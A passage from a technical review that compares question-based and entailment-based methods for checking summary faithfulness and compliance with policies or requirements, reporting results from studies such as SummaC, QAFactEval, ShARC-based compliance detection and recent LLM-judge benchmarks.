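| Answer selection | Noun phrases | Names only | 66.4% |
| Question generation | A large model trained on Demszky and colleagues' data | A smaller model trained on ordinary reading questions | 67.0% |
| Question answering | A large model that extracts phrases | A smaller model that writes its own answers | 75.7% |
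| Answer comparison | A trained model | Exact match | 68.4% |
| Unanswerable questions | Discard or score zero, as above | No special treatment | 67.4% |

The comparison of question-answering models may understate how much the choice of model matters. It used the same model throughout to classify questions as answerable or unanswerable, so changing the question-answering model could affect only the answers to questions classified as answerable.

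A more basic problem is that a question generated from a faulty summary can repeat the summary's error. From the kettle summary, a model might generate "What did the courier deliver to Ms Reed on Thursday?" According to the log, the courier delivered nothing to Ms Reed, so the correct answer is "unanswerable" and the metric marks "the kettle" as a mistake. If the questions about the courier and the day also mention Ms Reed, the score drops from 0.75 to 0. The metric then correctly rejects the summary, but it marks the kettle, the courier and the day as mistakes along with the recipient.

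Kamoi, Goyal and Durrett (2022), in *Shortcomings of Question Answering Based Factuality Frameworks for Error Localization*, showed that this happens often. In one set of single-sentence news summaries, 93.1% of the questions that QAFactEval generated from faulty summaries repeated a detail that wasn't in the article. They also tested whether QuestEval and QAFactEval could identify the incorrect phrases in a summary. On all three datasets, both did worse than a trivial program that flags any important word in the summary that doesn't appear in the source. That program would miss the error in the kettle summary, because "Ms Reed" appears in the log.

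Better question writing doesn't solve this, since Kamoi and colleagues still saw poor results when people wrote the questions. Short questions copy fewer of the summary's errors, but they can be too vague to answer. QAFactEval's questions are about 17 tokens long, against 10 for the alternatives, and Fabbri and colleagues thought the length might help the question-answering model. But these questions also copy the most errors, so their length probably made the metric better at judging whole summaries and worse at locating mistakes. Errors copied into the questions don't fully explain the poor results. In one dataset, QAFactEval cleared 7.7% of accurate phrases when the question copied an invented detail, and only 29.3% when it copied no error.

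### Splitting the texts and scoring the pairs

The simplest entailment-based metric gives an NLI classifier the whole document as the premise and the whole summary as the hypothesis. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which a good classifier put the probability that a document entailed a three-sentence summary at 0.91, even though nothing in the document supported the last sentence.

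Their method splits both texts into sentences and has the classifier score every pair of document and summary sentences. For each summary sentence, it keeps the highest entailment score from any document sentence. In the example above, these scores were 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, with the lowest belonging to the unsupported sentence. The metric averages them to give the summary a score of 0.67.

The kettle summary is a single sentence, so the metric scores three pairs. A good classifier might give 0.01 for the sentence about the order, 0.08 for the delivery and 0.01 for the complaint. The highest score is 0.08, so the metric would reject the summary.

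Taking the highest score makes the metric sensitive to outliers. Laban and colleagues therefore built a second version that learns how to combine all the scores a summary sentence receives. On a benchmark of six datasets, its balanced accuracy was 74.4%, compared with 72.1% for the simpler version.

Splitting can also separate facts that need to be read together. "The courier delivered the kettle to a neighbour" would be a correct summary, but no single sentence in the log entails it, because the delivery sentence uses only "it" for the kettle, which is named in the sentence before. Scoring the document two sentences at a time should help, but it raised the accuracy of the learned version only from 74.4% to 74.7%.

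Word overlap can also mislead a classifier. The wrong summary and the log's second sentence both describe a courier delivering something to someone on Thursday, so a classifier that relies on shared words could easily accept the summary. Words that don't appear in the source can have the opposite effect and lead a classifier to reject a correct summary. Fabbri and colleagues describe a summary about a football pundit who was unhappy with a player's England call-up. The learned version of SummaC mislabelled it, probably because the summary used words that weren't in the article.

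How much splitting helps depends heavily on the classifier's training. The simpler version scored 56.4% on whole texts and 70.3% on sentence pairs with a classifier trained only on MultiNLI. With a classifier also trained on VitaminC, a set of claims paired with evidence from Wikipedia, it scored 72.1% on both. The difficulty with long premises therefore came from particular classifiers, not from framing the check as entailment.

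Entailment also took much less computation. Huang and colleagues had already noted that question-based metrics require a lot of it. Laban and colleagues found that, on the same hardware, their entailment metrics processed about 430 documents a minute, while the question-based QuestEval processed about 23.

### Why researchers reached opposite conclusions

The lead changed twice in less than two years.

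| Study | Test | Question-based | Entailment-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 2020 | Choosing the consistent sentence from 373 pairs | QAGS, 72.1% | BERT trained on MultiNLI, 64.1% |
| Laban and colleagues, 2021 | Balanced accuracy on six datasets | QuestEval, 69.4% | SummaC, 74.4% |
| Fabbri and colleagues, 2021 | The same six, with one relabelled | QAFactEval, 77.8% | Classifier trained on MultiNLI, 75.7% |

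None of these studies used the same model and training data for both methods, and the question-based metrics always split the summary into smaller pieces. In the 2020 test, each premise was a single sentence from an article, so long documents can't explain why the MultiNLI classifier did badly. Its training is a more likely cause, since FactCC, an entailment-style classifier trained to find errors in summaries, scored 70.0% on the same pairs. QAGS got about eight more of the 373 pairs right than FactCC did.

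Fabbri and colleagues attribute the conflicting conclusions to researchers using different baselines, splitting the texts more or less finely, and often testing on a single dataset. In their own results, QAFactEval beat the MultiNLI classifier by 7.5 points on one of the six datasets and lost to it by 5.7 on another, so a researcher with only one of those two datasets could have concluded that either method was better, depending on which dataset it was.

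The average gap between QAFactEval and the MultiNLI classifier was 2.1 points. Choosing the wrong answers to ask about lowered QAFactEval's score by 11 points, and feeding whole texts to a classifier trained only on MultiNLI lowered SummaC's by 14. These choices within each method matter several times more than the choice between methods, so the ranking mostly reflects which team had tuned its metric more recently. I would not take any row of the table as evidence that one framing is better.

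The more durable finding is that the two kinds of metric make different mistakes. Fabbri and colleagues combined QAFactEval with the learned version of SummaC, fitted the combination to a small amount of human-labelled data from each dataset, and reached 79.5%. This was the only overall score in their study that showed a statistically significant improvement over earlier work. Fitting either metric alone to the same data brought no improvement. When trained on artificial errors instead of human labels, the combination scored 78.3%, barely more than QAFactEval alone.

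Honovich and colleagues came to a similar view after testing 12 metrics on 11 datasets of summaries, dialogue, paraphrases and factual claims. Large NLI models and question-based metrics performed best, and combining them worked better still. Every approach did poorly on long inputs. *TrueTeacher* (Gekhman, Herzig and colleagues, 2023) lists the top performers on this benchmark, including an NLI classifier with 11 billion parameters. That classifier is far larger than those in the table above, so here too the effect of framing can't be separated from the effect of model size.

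### Testing each claim directly

More recent methods don't compare two answers. They break a text into small claims and ask a classifier or an LLM whether the source supports each one. Cattan, Roit and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing Factual Inconsistencies in Attributable Text Generation*, present a method called QASemConsistency, which writes each claim as a question with its answer attached. The kettle summary would become:

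- Who delivered something? The courier.
- What did someone deliver? The kettle.
- Who did someone deliver something to? Ms Reed.
- When did someone deliver something? On Thursday.

The log supports every pair except the one about Ms Reed. The questions say "someone" and "something", so the wrong recipient can't appear in the checks on the kettle and the day. This avoids most of the copying that Kamoi and colleagues found.

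Cattan and colleagues asked crowd workers to judge 3,098 of these pairs, drawn from news summaries, biographies and answers from AI search engines, and then gave the pairs to a range of models. The NLI classifiers received the source as the premise and the question with its answer as the hypothesis. The LLMs received a few worked examples and had to answer yes or no. This appears to be the newest published comparison of NLI-style checkers with LLMs on this kind of task, although its LLMs date from 2024. The table gives balanced accuracy for some of the models.

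| Judge | Summaries | Biographies | Search answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLI classifier released with *TRUE*, 11 billion parameters | 61.4% | 72.5% | 68.5% |
| MiniCheck, an NLI-style checker, 770 million parameters | 70.4% | 78.0% | 76.3% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters | 70.0% | 78.0% | 77.1% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion, with claims rewritten as statements | 63.7% | 74.7% | 73.4% |
| GPT-4o | 75.7% | 82.4% | 79.2% |

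GPT-4o scored highest throughout, three to five points above MiniCheck. But MiniCheck matched an LLM about twelve times its size and scored well above the much larger classifier from *TRUE*. MiniCheck's developers trained it on examples generated with GPT-4, so its training probably explains its performance more than its size does. The judges all checked the same claims, which were reworded only in one Gemma 2 row. The gap between GPT-4o and MiniCheck therefore comes from the models and is not evidence about framing.

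The two Gemma 2 rows come much closer to a test of framing, because they use the same judge and the same claims. Each claim was a question with its answer ("Who ate something? John") in one condition and a statement ("John ate something") in the other. Accuracy was 3.3 to 6.3 points lower with statements. Cattan and colleagues had not expected this. They suggest that the question format helps by separating the action from the detail in dispute, and that words like "who" and "where" help by indicating what kind of detail it is.

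The drop could also come from rewriting errors. A smaller, 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 rewrote the claims, and Cattan and colleagues don't report how often it got them wrong. A few bad rewrites in every hundred would account for a good part of the drop. Chen and colleagues saw the opposite effect with a MultiNLI classifier, which did worse when it received a question and answer instead of a statement. An LLM's training data contains far more questions than such a classifier's, so both results could be right. Cattan and colleagues apparently thought people find statements easier, because they advised their crowd workers to turn each pair into a statement before judging it.

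### A small classifier against GPT-4o

Balamurali and Cheng (2025), in *Revisiting NLI*, used entailment to grade long answers to factual questions. The premise was the question with the LLM's answer, and the hypothesis was the same question with the reference answer. They added a flag for whether the reference answer appeared word for word in the response, and combined it with the entailment score using two learned weights. Their test set had 3,000 answers from five LLMs, and three people graded each answer.

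The abstract gives this method an accuracy of 89.9%, matching GPT-4o. The detailed results are lower, at 84.5% for the classifier with the flag and 83.6% for both GPT-4o and the classifier alone. The paper doesn't explain the difference, and the detailed figures are safer to use. Either way, the method was about as accurate as GPT-4o, since the 0.9-point gap in the detailed results is only 27 answers out of 3,000.

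Balamurali and Cheng made GPT-4o reply with a single 0 or 1, which left no room for reasoning, so the result does not show GPT-4o at its best. Under the same restriction, an LLM with 8 billion parameters reached only 56.2%, and its verdicts had almost no correlation with the human ones. They attribute this poor result to the restriction. Whether an LLM outperforms a classifier, and by how much, may therefore depend on how much the LLM can write before it answers.

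This experiment is closer to requirement checking than the summary metrics, because the response is the premise and someone wrote the hypothesis in advance. But the hypotheses were facts such as a name or a date. A flag for a word-for-word match is useful when the right answer is "1958", but it can't help decide whether an assistant confirmed an order number first.

### What carries over to requirement checking

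A requirement to stay within a source text is already a factual-consistency check. If the shop's rule is "Only state what is in our help pages", the help pages are the source and the assistant's reply is the text to check. A developer can split the reply into claims and test each one, as Cattan and colleagues do. Claims labelled "neutral" should fail as well as those labelled "contradiction", because the rule forbids anything the pages don't support.

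For most other requirements, the question-based metrics are a poor guide because they use "who" and "what" questions that software generates for each summary. A requirement check uses one yes/no question that the developer fixed in advance, as in the checklists that LLM judges fill in and the policies that researchers have split into questions. It therefore doesn't involve selecting answers, generating questions or comparing pairs of answers. Those are three of the steps where a bad choice lowered QAFactEval's score by about ten points. Because QAFactEval's narrow win over the MultiNLI classifier came from tuning those same steps, neither that win nor its weaknesses there are evidence for or against the question framing.

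Two of the problems remain. A judge can still misread a long text, as QAGS did with a third of its questions about articles. A fixed question can assume something false, as "Did the assistant apologise before offering the refund?" does when there was no refund. The hypothesis "The assistant apologised before offering the refund" makes the same assumption, so switching to entailment doesn't remove the need for a "not applicable" answer.

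SummaC's method of splitting needs more care in a requirement check, where the conversation is split and the hypothesis stays whole. Keeping the highest score suits a flat prohibition, because a single message that entails "The assistant gave a delivery date" is enough to establish a violation. But checking every message also gives the classifier more chances to be wrong. If it wrongly flags 1% of messages and its mistakes are independent, it will wrongly flag about 40% of 50-message conversations.

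Splitting the conversation into messages fails for the shop's full rule, because no single message shows both the date and the missing confirmation. Breaking the rule into small claims doesn't fully solve this. Cattan and colleagues point out that their method treats "John missed the train and arrived late" as equivalent to "John arrived late and missed the train". It could likewise establish that the assistant gave a date and confirmed the number, but not which it did first. A developer has to either record each message's position and compare the positions in code, or give the judge the whole conversation.

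Requirement checks should also drop the averaging step. An average of 0.67 is a reasonable grade for a summary with one bad sentence out of three, but an assistant that follows two rules and breaks the third has still broken a rule. If the third rule was about delivery dates, the assistant has promised the customer a Friday delivery that the shop may not be able to make.

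## Evidence from checking cases against policies

Checking a case against a written policy is closer to requirement checking than checking a summary is. A policy, like a requirement, is written in advance and applies to many cases, and the verdict is whether a case satisfies it. *Cross-Policy Compliance Detection via Question Answering* studies this task and is the source of the 25-point lead of questions over entailment. It appears to be the closest thing to a direct comparison of the two framings.

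### Policies as questions joined by a tree

Saeidi and colleagues took their policies from ShARC, which pairs government rules from the UK, the US and elsewhere with short scenarios about people who want to know whether a rule covers them. The test set has 133 policies and 1,099 scenarios. Each scenario complies, does not comply, or leaves out something needed to decide. In the paper's example, a person asks about housing benefit after moving but doesn't say when they moved.

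Two authors turned each policy into yes/no questions and an expression tree, a logical formula that joins the questions with AND, OR and NOT. Each policy has one to nine questions, and writing a tree took 113 seconds on average.

*Policy Compliance Detection via Expression Tree Inference*, a follow-up by Kotonya and colleagues, illustrates the trees with a relief programme open to homeowners and renters who have suffered physical damage and are in a county with a declared disaster. The policy becomes four questions, one each about the county, the damage, owning and renting, and the tree combines the answers as "county AND damage AND (owner OR renter)".

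The tree can often reach a verdict even when an answer is missing. AND gives "no" if any part is "no" and "yes" only if every part is "yes". OR gives "yes" if any part is "yes" and "no" only if every part is "no". Otherwise, both give "not enough information". NOT swaps "yes" and "no" and leaves a missing answer missing. The table applies these rules to three invented applicants.

| Applicant | County | Damage | Owner | Renter | Result |
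|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rents in a disaster county, doesn't mention damage | Yes | Missing | No | Yes | Not enough information |
| Rents in another county, doesn't mention damage | No | Missing | No | Yes | No |
| Has flood damage in a disaster county, doesn't say whether she owns or rents | Yes | Yes | Missing | Missing | Not enough information |

The tree also shows what to ask the first applicant next. The second applicant's missing answer doesn't affect the result. A person might accept the third applicant, since most people either own or rent their home, but the tree treats the two missing answers separately, so it can't use that fact.

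### The scores

Both methods used RoBERTa, a language model with about 125 million parameters, and both chose among three labels. The question method gave the model a scenario and one question at a time, then used the tree to combine the answers. The entailment method gave the model the whole policy and the scenario together.

The in-domain training data came from 482 other ShARC policies with 4,576 scenarios. Saeidi and colleagues derived the labels from the original conversations using a rule of thumb and describe them as noisy. They also trained each method on data unrelated to government policies.

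| Training data | Questions and tree | Entailment |
|---|---|---|
| Other government policies | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| BoolQ for questions, photo captions for entailment | 0.59 | 0.37 |

These figures are macro-accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the three labels, so a system that always gives the same answer scores 0.33. Each figure is an average over five training runs, whose scores differed by only a point or two.

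The model's accuracy was 0.68 on individual questions and 0.69 on whole policies. Accuracy on whole policies can be this high because the verdict often doesn't depend on every answer. If the model correctly answers that the second applicant's county has no declared disaster, wrong answers to the other three questions don't change the result. If a two-question policy needed both answers to be right, and errors were independent, 0.68 per question would give only 0.46 for the policy.

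### What else could explain the gap

The model and the number of labels can't explain the gap, because they were the same for both methods. The question method had other advantages, and the largest was probably the work experts had put into the trees. The annotators gave each test scenario an overall label, compared it with the tree's label, and sometimes corrected the tree when the two disagreed. The trees therefore fit the test cases better than a tree that a developer writes before seeing any cases.

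The question method also had more labels to learn from, because each training scenario had one compliance label but an average of 2.3 answered questions. This can't explain much of the gap, because the question method reached 0.60 with 500 scenarios, or roughly 1,100 answered questions, while the entailment method was still at 0.40 with more than 1,000 labeled scenarios.

The entailment method's input may also have left out the user's main question, such as whether they qualify for a benefit. Each ShARC scenario comes with this question, and the paper mentions it in describing the entailment input, but the format it prints contains only the policy and the scenario. If that format is complete, the classifier had to infer the question from those two texts. The method also used the policy as the premise, which suits entailment less well than using the case.

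A fairer test would keep the trees and rewrite each question as a hypothesis, such as "The applicant's home has physical damage", with the scenario as the premise. The same answers could then train both versions. Saeidi and colleagues did not run this test.

The paper gives no separate scores for policies with only one question, which might have offered a substitute because they leave nothing to split. It reports how each method's accuracy varies with the number of questions in a policy, using Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when there is no relationship. Tau was −0.12 for asking questions and −0.17 for entailment. Saeidi and colleagues conclude that complex policies reduce entailment's accuracy more, but both relationships are weak and the difference between them is small.

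A rough calculation suggests that entailment also did worse on one-question policies. Kotonya and colleagues found that 42.7% of the training policies needed only one question. If the test policies are similar and the two methods tied on the one-question policies, the other 57% would have to account for the whole 25-point gap, so the methods would differ by about 44 points on those. Unless the question method did better on multi-question policies than on one-question policies, entailment would then score at most 0.25 on the multi-question policies, below the 0.33 it would get by always giving the same answer.

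Splitting is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. But the question form isn't necessarily the cause either, because even for a one-question policy, an expert had reduced a passage of official prose to one clear sentence.

### How people did

Saeidi and colleagues also had two volunteers judge 50 cases, each under a different policy. The volunteers took an average of 39 seconds per case to give one compliance label and 27 seconds to answer all of the policy's questions. Saving 12 seconds per case makes up for the 113 seconds it takes to write a tree after about ten cases.

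Agreement between the volunteers also improved, as measured by Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.38 for the compliance labels and 0.49 for the individual answers. It rose to 0.70 for the labels derived from those answers using the trees, because many disagreements over answers didn't affect the verdict.

The volunteers said the entailment task was harder because they had to break the policy down in their heads. In the question task, someone had already done that for them. They would probably have been about as quick to mark "The applicant's home has physical damage" as true or false as to answer the equivalent question. They also judged the same 50 cases both ways, and the paper doesn't report the order, so familiarity with the cases may account for some of the time saved.

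### Taking the expert away

Kotonya and colleagues tested how much the method depends on experts by having software write the questions and the trees. One language model split the policy into simple sentences, a classifier picked the ones that mattered, and another model turned them into questions. A third model wrote the tree as a formula, one symbol at a time, while a filter blocked any symbol that would make the formula invalid.

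| Method | Macro-accuracy |
|---|---|
| Expert questions and trees | 0.70 |
| Questions and trees written by language models | 0.47 |
| Questions and trees written by simple pattern rules | 0.47 |
| Entailment | 0.44 |

Without the experts, the lead over entailment shrank from 26 points to three. The model was still answering yes/no questions about a scenario, so the question form alone can't have produced the original lead. Badly written hypotheses would presumably have failed too, so this result doesn't favour entailment either.

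A human evaluator found 94% of the generated questions intelligible, and 79% matched an expert's question exactly. But one bad question can make a policy's verdict wrong, and so can an incorrect tree. When the software was given the experts' questions, 63% of its trees were logically equivalent to the experts' trees, compared with 47% for always choosing the most common tree for that number of questions. The paper's higher figure of 88% comes from a human evaluation of only the 96 trees whose questions all matched the experts'.

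Newer models still often get this kind of conversion wrong. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) tried to turn 372 policies about who may access what into working code. A pipeline that broke the job into steps produced correct code for 50.3% of them, compared with 15.3% for a single prompt. Much of the gap arose because the single prompt gave usable output for only 77 policies. On those 77, the single prompt's code passed 85.7% of the positive tests and the pipeline's passed 92.2%. The shop has a handful of rules, so having a person write the trees would be safer.

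### Entailment on tax law

Saeidi and colleagues argue that policies are too complex for entailment, and cite *A Dataset for Statutory Reasoning in Tax Law Entailment and Question Answering* (Holzenberger, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2020). The paper pairs simplified subsections of US tax law with short descriptions of taxpayers. For each subsection, the researchers wrote one case to which it applies and one to which it doesn't, so guessing scores 50%. They used 176 cases for training and 100 for testing.

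BERT, a language model in the same family as RoBERTa, scored between 48% and 53% when it received the statute and the case. One version scored 55% without the statute. The margin of error was about eight points, so none of these scores is distinguishable from guessing, and the models had evidently not learned to use the statute. Extra training on 900 million tokens of court opinions didn't help.

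The same BERT set-up reached 73.6% on data from the older entailment competitions, so it could learn entailment between ordinary sentences. It failed when it had to learn from 176 examples how to apply dense legal text. BERT might also have failed if asked a yes/no question about the same subsection, but Holzenberger and colleagues didn't try that. Their dataset includes questions about how much tax a person owes, but these don't help the comparison because the statutes were too long for BERT and it had to answer without them.

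They also translated the statutes and cases by hand into Prolog, a programming language for logic, and got every case right. This shows that the rules settle all the cases, but people had done the reading, which a judge would have to do itself. Expression trees divide the work in a similar way, except that a model reads the case.

### When entailment came out ahead

Fazelnia, Koscinski and colleagues (2024) found the reverse ranking for software specifications in *Lessons from the Use of Natural Language Inference (NLI) in Requirements Engineering*. They sorted specification statements by type, such as security or usability. They trained RoBERTa as an NLI classifier, with the statement as the premise and a description of a type as the hypothesis, for example "This requirement is about keeping user sensitive information private". They gave ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) the same kind of description and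 asked it whether the statement belonged to the type, yes or no.

The NLI classifier averaged an F1 score of 83 and beat ChatGPT on ten of the 11 types. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a method raises false alarms or misses cases. In a second task, which involved finding defects such as ambiguous wording, the classifier beat ChatGPT on all six kinds of defect, although one kind had only four examples.

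This doesn't show that entailment is the better framing, because the classifier had trained on labelled examples from the same dataset and ChatGPT had none. GPT-3.5 is also several generations old. In addition, the sample prompts define one type and then ask whether the statement belongs to another, "scalability". This is probably a slip in the paper, but if the prompts were used as printed, they would have confused any model.

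A comparison among versions of RoBERTa is more useful because they all had the same training examples. One version received the statement followed by "This requirement is" and the name of the type. The NLI version received a full description of the type instead, and scored higher on nine of the 11 types. Both used declarative sentences, so the NLI version probably did better because its longer hypothesis defined the type. Adding such a definition to a yes/no question should help just as much.

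### Splitting one rule into conditions

More recent studies use LLMs to compare whole-policy checks with smaller ones. *PolicyGuard* (Malik, Singh and Azad, 2026) checked five confidentiality agreements against 95 of a company's guidelines, and the company's legal team verified the labels for the resulting 475 decisions. The system rewrites each guideline as a precise rule and splits the rule into small assertions, with a true/false question for each. An LLM answers the questions using relevant clauses of the agreement, and a logic program combines the answers.

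The table shows the results with GPT-4.1. An LLM can change its answer between identical runs, so the last column counts only decisions that were correct in all ten runs.

| What the LLM had to do | Right in one run | Right in all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Apply the original guideline | 76.1% | 69.1% |
| Apply the guideline with a more precise version of the rule | 84.4% | 79.3% |
| Answer separate questions for the logic program | 93.4% | 92.1% |

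Making the rule more precise, before splitting it, produced nearly half of the improvement. The rest came from the other parts of the full system, including splitting the rule, selecting clauses and combining the answers in code. Selecting clauses doesn't seem to have helped by itself, since prompts containing the whole guideline did no better when given only the relevant parts of the contract. The developers had also tested each rule on an example and fixed the ones that failed, an advantage the plain prompts didn't have.

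The whole-guideline prompts raised so many false alarms that they were less accurate than always answering "compliant", which is 86.5% accurate. F1 for detecting breaches is therefore more informative than accuracy. The full system had an F1 of 73.7, while the prompts reached at most 42.9. With Qwen-3-8B, a much smaller model, the full system still scored 61.6.

A stronger model can make up much of the difference. On a subset of 40 guidelines and four contracts, the system scored 70.8 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude Cowork, an assistant that read the original guidelines, scored 52.6 with Sonnet 4.6 and 65.4 with the more capable Opus 4.6. All these results concern one company's confidential guidelines, so other researchers can't repeat the test.

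Each small question in this system is about whether the contract text supports an assertion, so it is an entailment test written as a question.

### Splitting a list into separate rules

Splitting a check into separate prompts can also make it worse. Cisneros-Velarde (2026), in *Policy Compliance of User Requests in Natural Language for AI Systems*, tested 225 requests to an AI system against nine policies, all prohibitions, such as a ban on asking for session cookies. In one condition, the LLM received all nine policies in a single prompt and had to identify any the request violated. In another, it received a separate prompt for each policy. A verdict counted as correct only if the LLM found no violations in a compliant request or identified the policy that a noncompliant request violated.

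| Model | All nine in one prompt | One prompt each | One prompt each, asking about the forbidden action |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B | 55.1% | 27.6% | 35.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 25.8% | 26.7% | 36.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.7% | 0% | 45.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 49.8% | 13.3% | 43.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 14.7% | 0% | 30.7% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0% | 0% | 27.1% |

Separate prompts lowered accuracy for four of the six models and raised it by less than a point for one. One reason is that a compliant request now has to pass nine checks, so false alarms add up. The same thing happens when a judge checks every message in a conversation separately.

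Splitting a single rule into conditions has the opposite effect. The shop's rule is broken only if the assistant gave a date and had not confirmed the order number. If the judge wrongly finds each condition met 10% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will wrongly find both met only 1% of the time. This fits the results of Malik and colleagues, whose system raised far fewer false alarms than whole-guideline prompts. Their system also missed fewer breaches than the simplest of those prompts, which this arithmetic doesn't explain.

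The last column shows that the wording of the small checks also matters. Cisneros-Velarde asked whether a request was associated with the forbidden action, instead of whether it complied with the prohibition. Every model improved, although gpt-oss-120B still did much better with all nine policies in one prompt.

A single prompt can produce a separate verdict for each policy or requirement. *AdaGuard* (2026) gives the model a list of policies and tells it to reason about each one in isolation, passing a policy only if the text satisfies every part of it. An unrelated system that is also called *PolicyGuard* (2026) checks customer-service agents before they act. Its basic prompt lists every requirement in a policy and has the LLM mark each one "met" or "not met". The system blocks the action if any requirement is not met. The prompt also tells the LLM to trust only details that the company's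 own tools have confirmed. For example, an order number that a customer types into the chat would not count as confirmed until the assistant had looked it up.

Checking rules in isolation can also hide how they interact. In another of their tasks, Fazelnia and colleagues looked for conflicts between specification statements. One statement says the system emails the owner of a locked account, another says it also sends a text message, and a third says anyone notified by email gets no text message. These statements conflict only when all three are taken together. The NLI classifier compared statements in pairs and missed such conflicts, while ChatGPT was given the whole list and found some of them. The shop would have a similar problem if a separate rule let the assistant give dates to business customers without an order number. A judge given only the original rule would flag those replies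 as breaches, so the developer has to add the exception to the tree: "gave a date AND had not confirmed the number AND NOT a business customer".

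## Question or statement with the same LLM judge

The policy studies compared systems that differed in how much work an expert had done in advance. A developer who already uses an LLM judge can run a cleaner comparison by keeping the model, the conversation and the rule the same and only changing the question to a statement. In practice the answer labels tend to change too, because each format has its own customary set.

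### Three prompts for one rule

The table shows the shop's rule in three formats, each worded so that the favourable label means compliance. The judge checks the reply that promises a parcel on Friday without an order number.

| Format | What the judge reads after the conversation | Labels | Right label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no question | "Did the assistant avoid giving a delivery date before confirming the order number?" | Yes, no | No |
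| Criterion statement | "The assistant gives no delivery date before confirming the order number." | Met, not met | Not met |
| Premise and hypothesis | "Does the conversation entail that the assistant gave no delivery date before confirming the order number?" | Entailment, neutral, contradiction | Contradiction |

The third prompt is also a question, because a developer has to tell an LLM what to do with a hypothesis, and the obvious way is to ask whether the conversation entails it. An NLI classifier needs no such instruction because it is trained for only one task. With an LLM, the developer chooses between asking about the reply and asking about a sentence that describes the reply. These options differ much less than a question-answering model and a classifier do.

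Tests of instruction following commonly use the question format. InFoBench, a 2024 benchmark, splits each complex instruction into simple questions, and *MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) reuses some of them to test judges. For example, an instruction to write two grammatical sentences without the letter "e" becomes three questions, about the number of sentences, the letter and the grammar. The paper shows the response "Sunlight glows on a still pond. A fox hops near a lone tree." It fails only the question about the letter.

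*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) uses the criterion format of AutoRubric, an open-source program that gives a judge a response and a criterion. The judge marks a yes-or-no criterion as MET, UNMET or CANNOT_ASSESS.

The third label means something different in each system. Suppose the shop's assistant asks for the order number and gives a date in the same message, without waiting for an answer. Lee and colleagues' judges can answer "yes", "partial" or "no", and a lenient one might choose "partial" because the assistant did ask. CANNOT_ASSESS and "neutral" would both be wrong, since the conversation shows what happened. If the requirement is that the assistant confirmed the number, and the start of the conversation is missing, CANNOT_ASSESS and "neutral" both fit. But Lee and colleagues define "no" as "clearly violated or missing", so a judge following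 their instructions could reasonably answer "no".

Rao and Callison-Burch's judges also rate some qualities on a scale, where the extra option is "Cannot assess / not applicable". This option covers both a transcript that was cut off and a rule whose condition never arose.

### Leaving the rule as a command

Two other benchmarks leave the rule as written. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,446 constraints from real conversations with chatbots, such as "Don't use any pronouns." It gives the judge the constraint and asks, "Does the following answer satisfy the constraint?" The judge can reason first but must end with yes or no.

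*IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) also keeps the requirements as commands or "should" sentences. Its judge explains its reasoning and then picks one of two statements, "The AI assistant's response follows this constraint" or the same sentence with "does not follow".

A fixed wrapper like either of these works for any rule and avoids conversion errors. The judge has to decide what the rule's terms cover unless the developer defines them, as it does when the premise contains a whole policy.

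These prompts also show why "question" and "statement" are loose descriptions of a judge prompt. The requirement, the instruction around it and the verdict can each take a different form. In *SEQUOR* the judge answers a question about a command, while in *IF-RewardBench* it chooses a statement about one.

### How accurate judges are on single requirements

The four studies give a fair picture of how well recent judges check one requirement at a time.

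| Study | Requirement | Verdict | Requirements per prompt | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Question | Yes, partial, no | All | 85.8% correct (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Rao and Callison-Burch, yes-or-no criteria | Criterion text | MET, UNMET, CANNOT_ASSESS | One for LLMs, all for decision models | 81.0% on chemistry answers (Jev), 79.6% on health chatbot replies (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
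| Wen and colleagues | Command or "should" sentence | Follows, does not follow | All | F1 of 0.68 on violations (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| Canaverde and colleagues | Mostly commands | Yes, no | One | 94.9% correct (GLM-4.7) |

The studies used different models and responses, and the highest score comes from the easiest test, so the last column doesn't show that asking "Does the answer satisfy the constraint?" works better than testing a statement.

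Canaverde and colleagues paired 500 constraints with 500 tasks and had two LLMs write answers for each pair, one that followed the constraint and one that deliberately broke it. The four judges they tried caught at least 98% of the answers written to break a constraint but accepted only 85% to 91% of those written to follow one. Deliberate breaches are probably more obvious than the mistakes an assistant makes when trying to comply. Some of the answers meant to follow a constraint may have been faulty, since the researchers checked only a sample by hand, and a judge that rightly rejected one would have been marked wrong.

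The choice of constraints also helped the judges. To remove subjective constraints, Canaverde and colleagues kept only those on which three LLMs agreed at least 70% of the time. Those three LLMs were among the four judges they then tested.

Wen and colleagues found the opposite weakness using human-labelled mistakes that 16 LLMs made while trying to follow instructions. The table gives F1 scores, from 0 to 1, for recognising constraints that a response followed and those it violated. The first row shows the scores of a new group of people doing the same task.

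| Judge | Followed | Violated |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.923 | 0.744 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.909 | 0.681 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.887 | 0.610 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.882 | 0.496 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.845 | 0.335 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.801 | 0.151 |

The responses followed about three-quarters of the constraints, so a judge that always answered "follows" would score roughly 0.85 in the first column, about the same as Llama 3.3. Only the second column measures whether a judge can catch violations, and the models differ greatly there. People scored just 0.744 on violations, so part of the gap between Gemini 3 Pro and a perfect score comes from disagreement about what counts as following a constraint. The judges did best on requirements about numbers and format, and worse on requirements about style or about staying in a given role or scenario.

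Accuracy is even less informative in *MCJudgeBench*. Of its 653 constraints, 555 have the label "yes", so a judge that always outputs "yes" is right 85.0% of the time. Lee and colleagues tested seven models, four of them both with and without reasoning, and only three of the 11 set-ups beat that figure, with the best reaching 85.8%.

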